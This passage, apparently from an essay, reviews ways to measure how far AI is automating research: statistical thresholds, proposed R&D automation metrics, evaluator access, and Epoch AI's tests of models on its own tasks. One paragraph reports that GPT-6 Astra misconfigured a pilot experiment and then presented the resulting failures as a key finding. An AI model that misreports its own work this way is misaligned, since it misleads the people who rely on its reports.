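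It also recommends a stricter statistical threshold for new causal claims. If AI made no difference, a result at least as extreme as the one observed should occur less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. The 19% slowdown METR reported in 2025 doesn't meet this standard, because its confidence interval of 2% to 39% corresponds to a probability of about 3%. The study of penetration testers, where the person with AI won in 18 of 20 pairs, meets it easily.

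A trial needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of meeting the stricter threshold, which matters when recruiting is already difficult. The threshold is sensible for deciding what researchers should treat as established, but it would be a poor rule for the official responsible for the power grid, who may need to act on much weaker evidence.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics of how much AI is automating AI research and what effects this has. It recommends that companies measure how AI is changing their work as it happens. They could use time-tracking software to record how researchers spend their time, which would be more reliable than asking them to remember. They could also record how often AI-written code and analyses contain defects, and keep a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

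No single metric is enough, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. One of their metrics is the share of research spending that goes to computing, which might rise as AI replaces staff. But suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on staff, so computing's share is 60%. If computing prices rise by 50% and the company buys the same amount, the share rises to 69% without any extra automation. Knowing the number of researchers would help distinguish the two explanations.

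Many companies would consider these figures sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. But totals could hide the change people are looking for. If AI agents' share of computing at one of four equally large companies jumped from 10% to 50% while the others stayed at 10%, the average would rise only to 20%.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes rating AI from 0 to 5 on each of more than 60 research tasks. O\*NET is the US government's database of what people do in different jobs. With separate ratings, success at coding would be less likely to hide failure at choosing experiments, but someone would still have to judge how well AI does each task.

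Outside evaluators with access to a company can find things that readers of its public reports cannot. METR, for example, calculated the figure of 1.97 behind Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2". But the company decides who gets access, and in METR's case Anthropic also redacted much of the most informative evidence.

As a partial solution, STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if an independent organisation sees them and confirms in writing that it has done so. Evaluators could go further by publishing two conclusions, one based on the public evidence and one based on everything they saw. If METR said, for example, that the public evidence suggested a speedup of 1.5x and all the evidence suggested 2x, readers would know how much of the estimate they were taking on trust without learning the company's secrets.

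### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most organisations can't run a randomised trial, but they can test AI on their own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggested picking tasks that people do in their jobs, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test regularly. In the first test, in February, AI failed at every task.

The expanded version in October used 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

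This design addresses several common problems with anecdotes. Epoch AI chose the tasks before it knew the results, so it counted failures as well as successes. The ban on human help kept the models from getting credit for their users' work. Staff judged the output by the standards they would apply to a colleague, which let them assess work that a computer can't grade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every finished task, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so this result doesn't show that AI could do 65% of the work.

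In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who saw only the write-up could have posted a convincing anecdote about an AI that designed an experiment and made a discovery.

When Epoch AI repeated the test in November, every model again fell short of its standard for employees, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. For an organisation with similar work, the difference on the test may matter more than the benchmark scores.

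The October scores come from 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so luck could have changed them a good deal. Results from a research organisation may not apply to a hospital or a bank. Anyone who copies the method should hide which work came from AI, since graders who know may be harsher or more generous.

Removing tasks that AI has mastered can make progress look slower. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If a model scores 65% on the 11 remaining tasks and would have scored 100% on the chart task, including that task would raise the average to about 68%. The effect grows as more tasks are removed, so testers should publish a list of the tasks they removed.

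The test is direct evidence of how often AI can do a job unaided, and repeating it can show a trend. It doesn't measure uplift. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements might save an employee half a day, or fixing it might take longer than writing her own. Epoch AI could measure uplift by giving employees the AI's draft for a randomly chosen half of their tasks and timing every task.
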